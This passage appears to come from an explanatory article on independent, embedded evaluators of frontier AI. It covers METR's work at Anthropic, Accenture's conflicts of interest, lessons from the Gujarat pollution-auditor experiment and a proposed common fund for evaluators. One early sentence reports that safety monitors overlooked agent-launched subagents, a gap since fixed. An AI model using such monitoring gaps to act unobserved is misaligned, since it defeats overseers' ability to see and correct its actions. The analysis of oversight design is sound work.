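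The evaluator also found that the monitors overlooked subagents, the helpers that an agent launches to do part of its work. Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours. The fix was good for safety, but it means the monitoring now partly reflects METR's findings.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends making such arrangements continuous, so that evaluators can follow each repair to completion and check that it keeps working. But after a year, an evaluator who reported one flaw a week would also be judging about 50 repairs that they had shaped.

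The paper proposes several ways to protect evaluators' independence. One is to rotate evaluators between successive reviews, which makes them less likely to grow too close to the developer's staff and brings in people who didn't suggest the earlier repairs. However, each newcomer must learn the developer's systems, and the organisation needs enough people to rotate. If METR replaced two of its six embedded staff every six months, the whole team would change in 18 months, and four people who already knew the systems would remain after each change. But the newcomers would learn the job from the people who made the earlier recommendations, and might well adopt their assumptions.

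The paper's cooling-off periods apply only when an evaluator takes a job at the developer or one of its competitors, so an evaluator can still test a repair they suggested last month. Editorial control doesn't prevent this either. It lets evaluators publish unwelcome findings but doesn't help them find what they have overlooked. The paper also considers it impractical to exclude everyone with earlier connections to a developer, because so few people have the expertise.

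Anthropic has given METR fairly strong publication rights. It can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices, Reuters reported, though it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to the redactions. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

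Giving one evaluator access to evidence can still leave everyone else without it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that this assessment was separate from the embedded programme. He defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping others go faster, but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check.

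Readers can't provide the second judgement in such a case, however carefully METR discloses its role. Another evaluator would need access to the same evidence. It could visit for a few weeks to read the unredacted report and test the fixes that the embedded team had prompted.

The embedded team could make that visit much more productive by pointing out which systems had changed and confirming that the visitors were attacking the version in use, which outsiders often can't verify. The team would report these facts and leave others to judge the safeguards.

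### Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic

Anthropic's first announced partner for embedded evaluation was Accenture, not METR. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September. The work will include red-teaming, assessing whether models behave as intended, and testing safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work.

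That investment could greatly reduce the shortage of evaluators. The deal is also non-exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Accenture plans to work with other developers, and Anthropic expects that leading developers will eventually use several evaluators at once.

But Accenture already had another business relationship with Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help companies adopt its AI model Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. A damaging report from Faculty on Claude's safeguards could make Claude harder for Accenture, Faculty's parent company, to sell. NPR found that the press releases about the evaluation partnership didn't address this potential conflict.

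AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is also paying Accenture directly for its evaluation work. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter on what embedded evaluators need to be "meaningfully independent". One condition was that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with leading AI developers. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic, which has 30,000 trained staff, is hard to reconcile with that condition. The signatories also ruled out payment that depends on an evaluator's findings, but nothing in the announcement suggests that Accenture is paid that way.

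These financial conflicts don't show that Faculty would be judging its own work. Self-review would occur if Faculty's staff recommended changes to a safeguard and then tested it, or if Accenture's consultants helped design protections that Faculty later assessed. The September announcement left open whether either could happen, since many of the details were "still being worked out".

Anthropic's update in October described METR's access and publication rights in some detail, but Accenture's terms remained vague. Reuters reported that Anthropic was creating three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio in the lowest, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. It described the other partnerships as early-stage, with more limited rights than METR's. Neither Anthropic nor Accenture appears to have published fuller terms since, so readers can't tell whether Faculty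 may publish a critical report without permission, or whether its testers are separate from anyone who advises on safeguards.

Accenture could still be useful as one of two testers. Faculty might advise on a safeguard and leave the final test to an organisation without a stake in selling Claude. If the other organisation gave the advice and Faculty ran the final test, Faculty wouldn't be testing its own advice, but it would still have a commercial reason to be lenient.

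### Who should choose and pay the second tester

A developer that appoints the second tester can choose one it expects to be easy to satisfy. The best evidence on changing this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

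Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For the two-year experiment, the researchers randomly divided several hundred plants into two groups. One kept the old system. In the other, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to plants, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

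Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Their more honest reports also led the plants they audited to cut pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. It also tested how auditors are appointed and paid, rather than how well people review their own work. The auditors could measure the pollution correctly but had a financial reason to misreport it. The biologist has no such reason but might fail to think of an attack, and payment from a central fund wouldn't change that.

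Repeat measurements are only partly applicable to AI. A second technician can put a probe in the same chimney and should get a similar reading. A second evaluator can likewise repeat the biologist's attacks and score the answers again, which would catch false or lenient scoring with fairly little effort. But this won't reveal attacks the biologist never tried, so at least some of the checks have to be new searches for flaws.

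Central appointment could reduce self-review, but only if whoever makes the appointments knows who advised on which safeguards. Purely random assignment, as in Gujarat, would pick the biologist a quarter of the time if there were four qualified evaluators.

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a common fund that would select and pay evaluators. A nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at $10 million to $50 million. The fund would also rotate evaluators after they had worked with one company for a set period. Their main concern is financial dependence, so the fund would still need to ask evaluators about earlier advice on safeguards when deciding who is eligible.

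The contributions that Koivula and Tlaie propose for a common fund look small beside recent commitments. Anthropic's investment in its partnership with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, four times the highest contribution in the proposal. Anthropic also said, in an announcement quoted by AFP, that funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

If a handful of the fund's administrators chose every evaluator, their preferences and blind spots would affect the whole industry. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned against letting a few entities control oversight. The fund could reduce this risk by choosing second testers whose methods differ from the adviser's, even if those testers have a shorter track record.

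Developers would also still control access to their models. Unless they agreed in advance to give the fund's evaluators enough time and information, the fund could pay for 20 days of testing and get only four.
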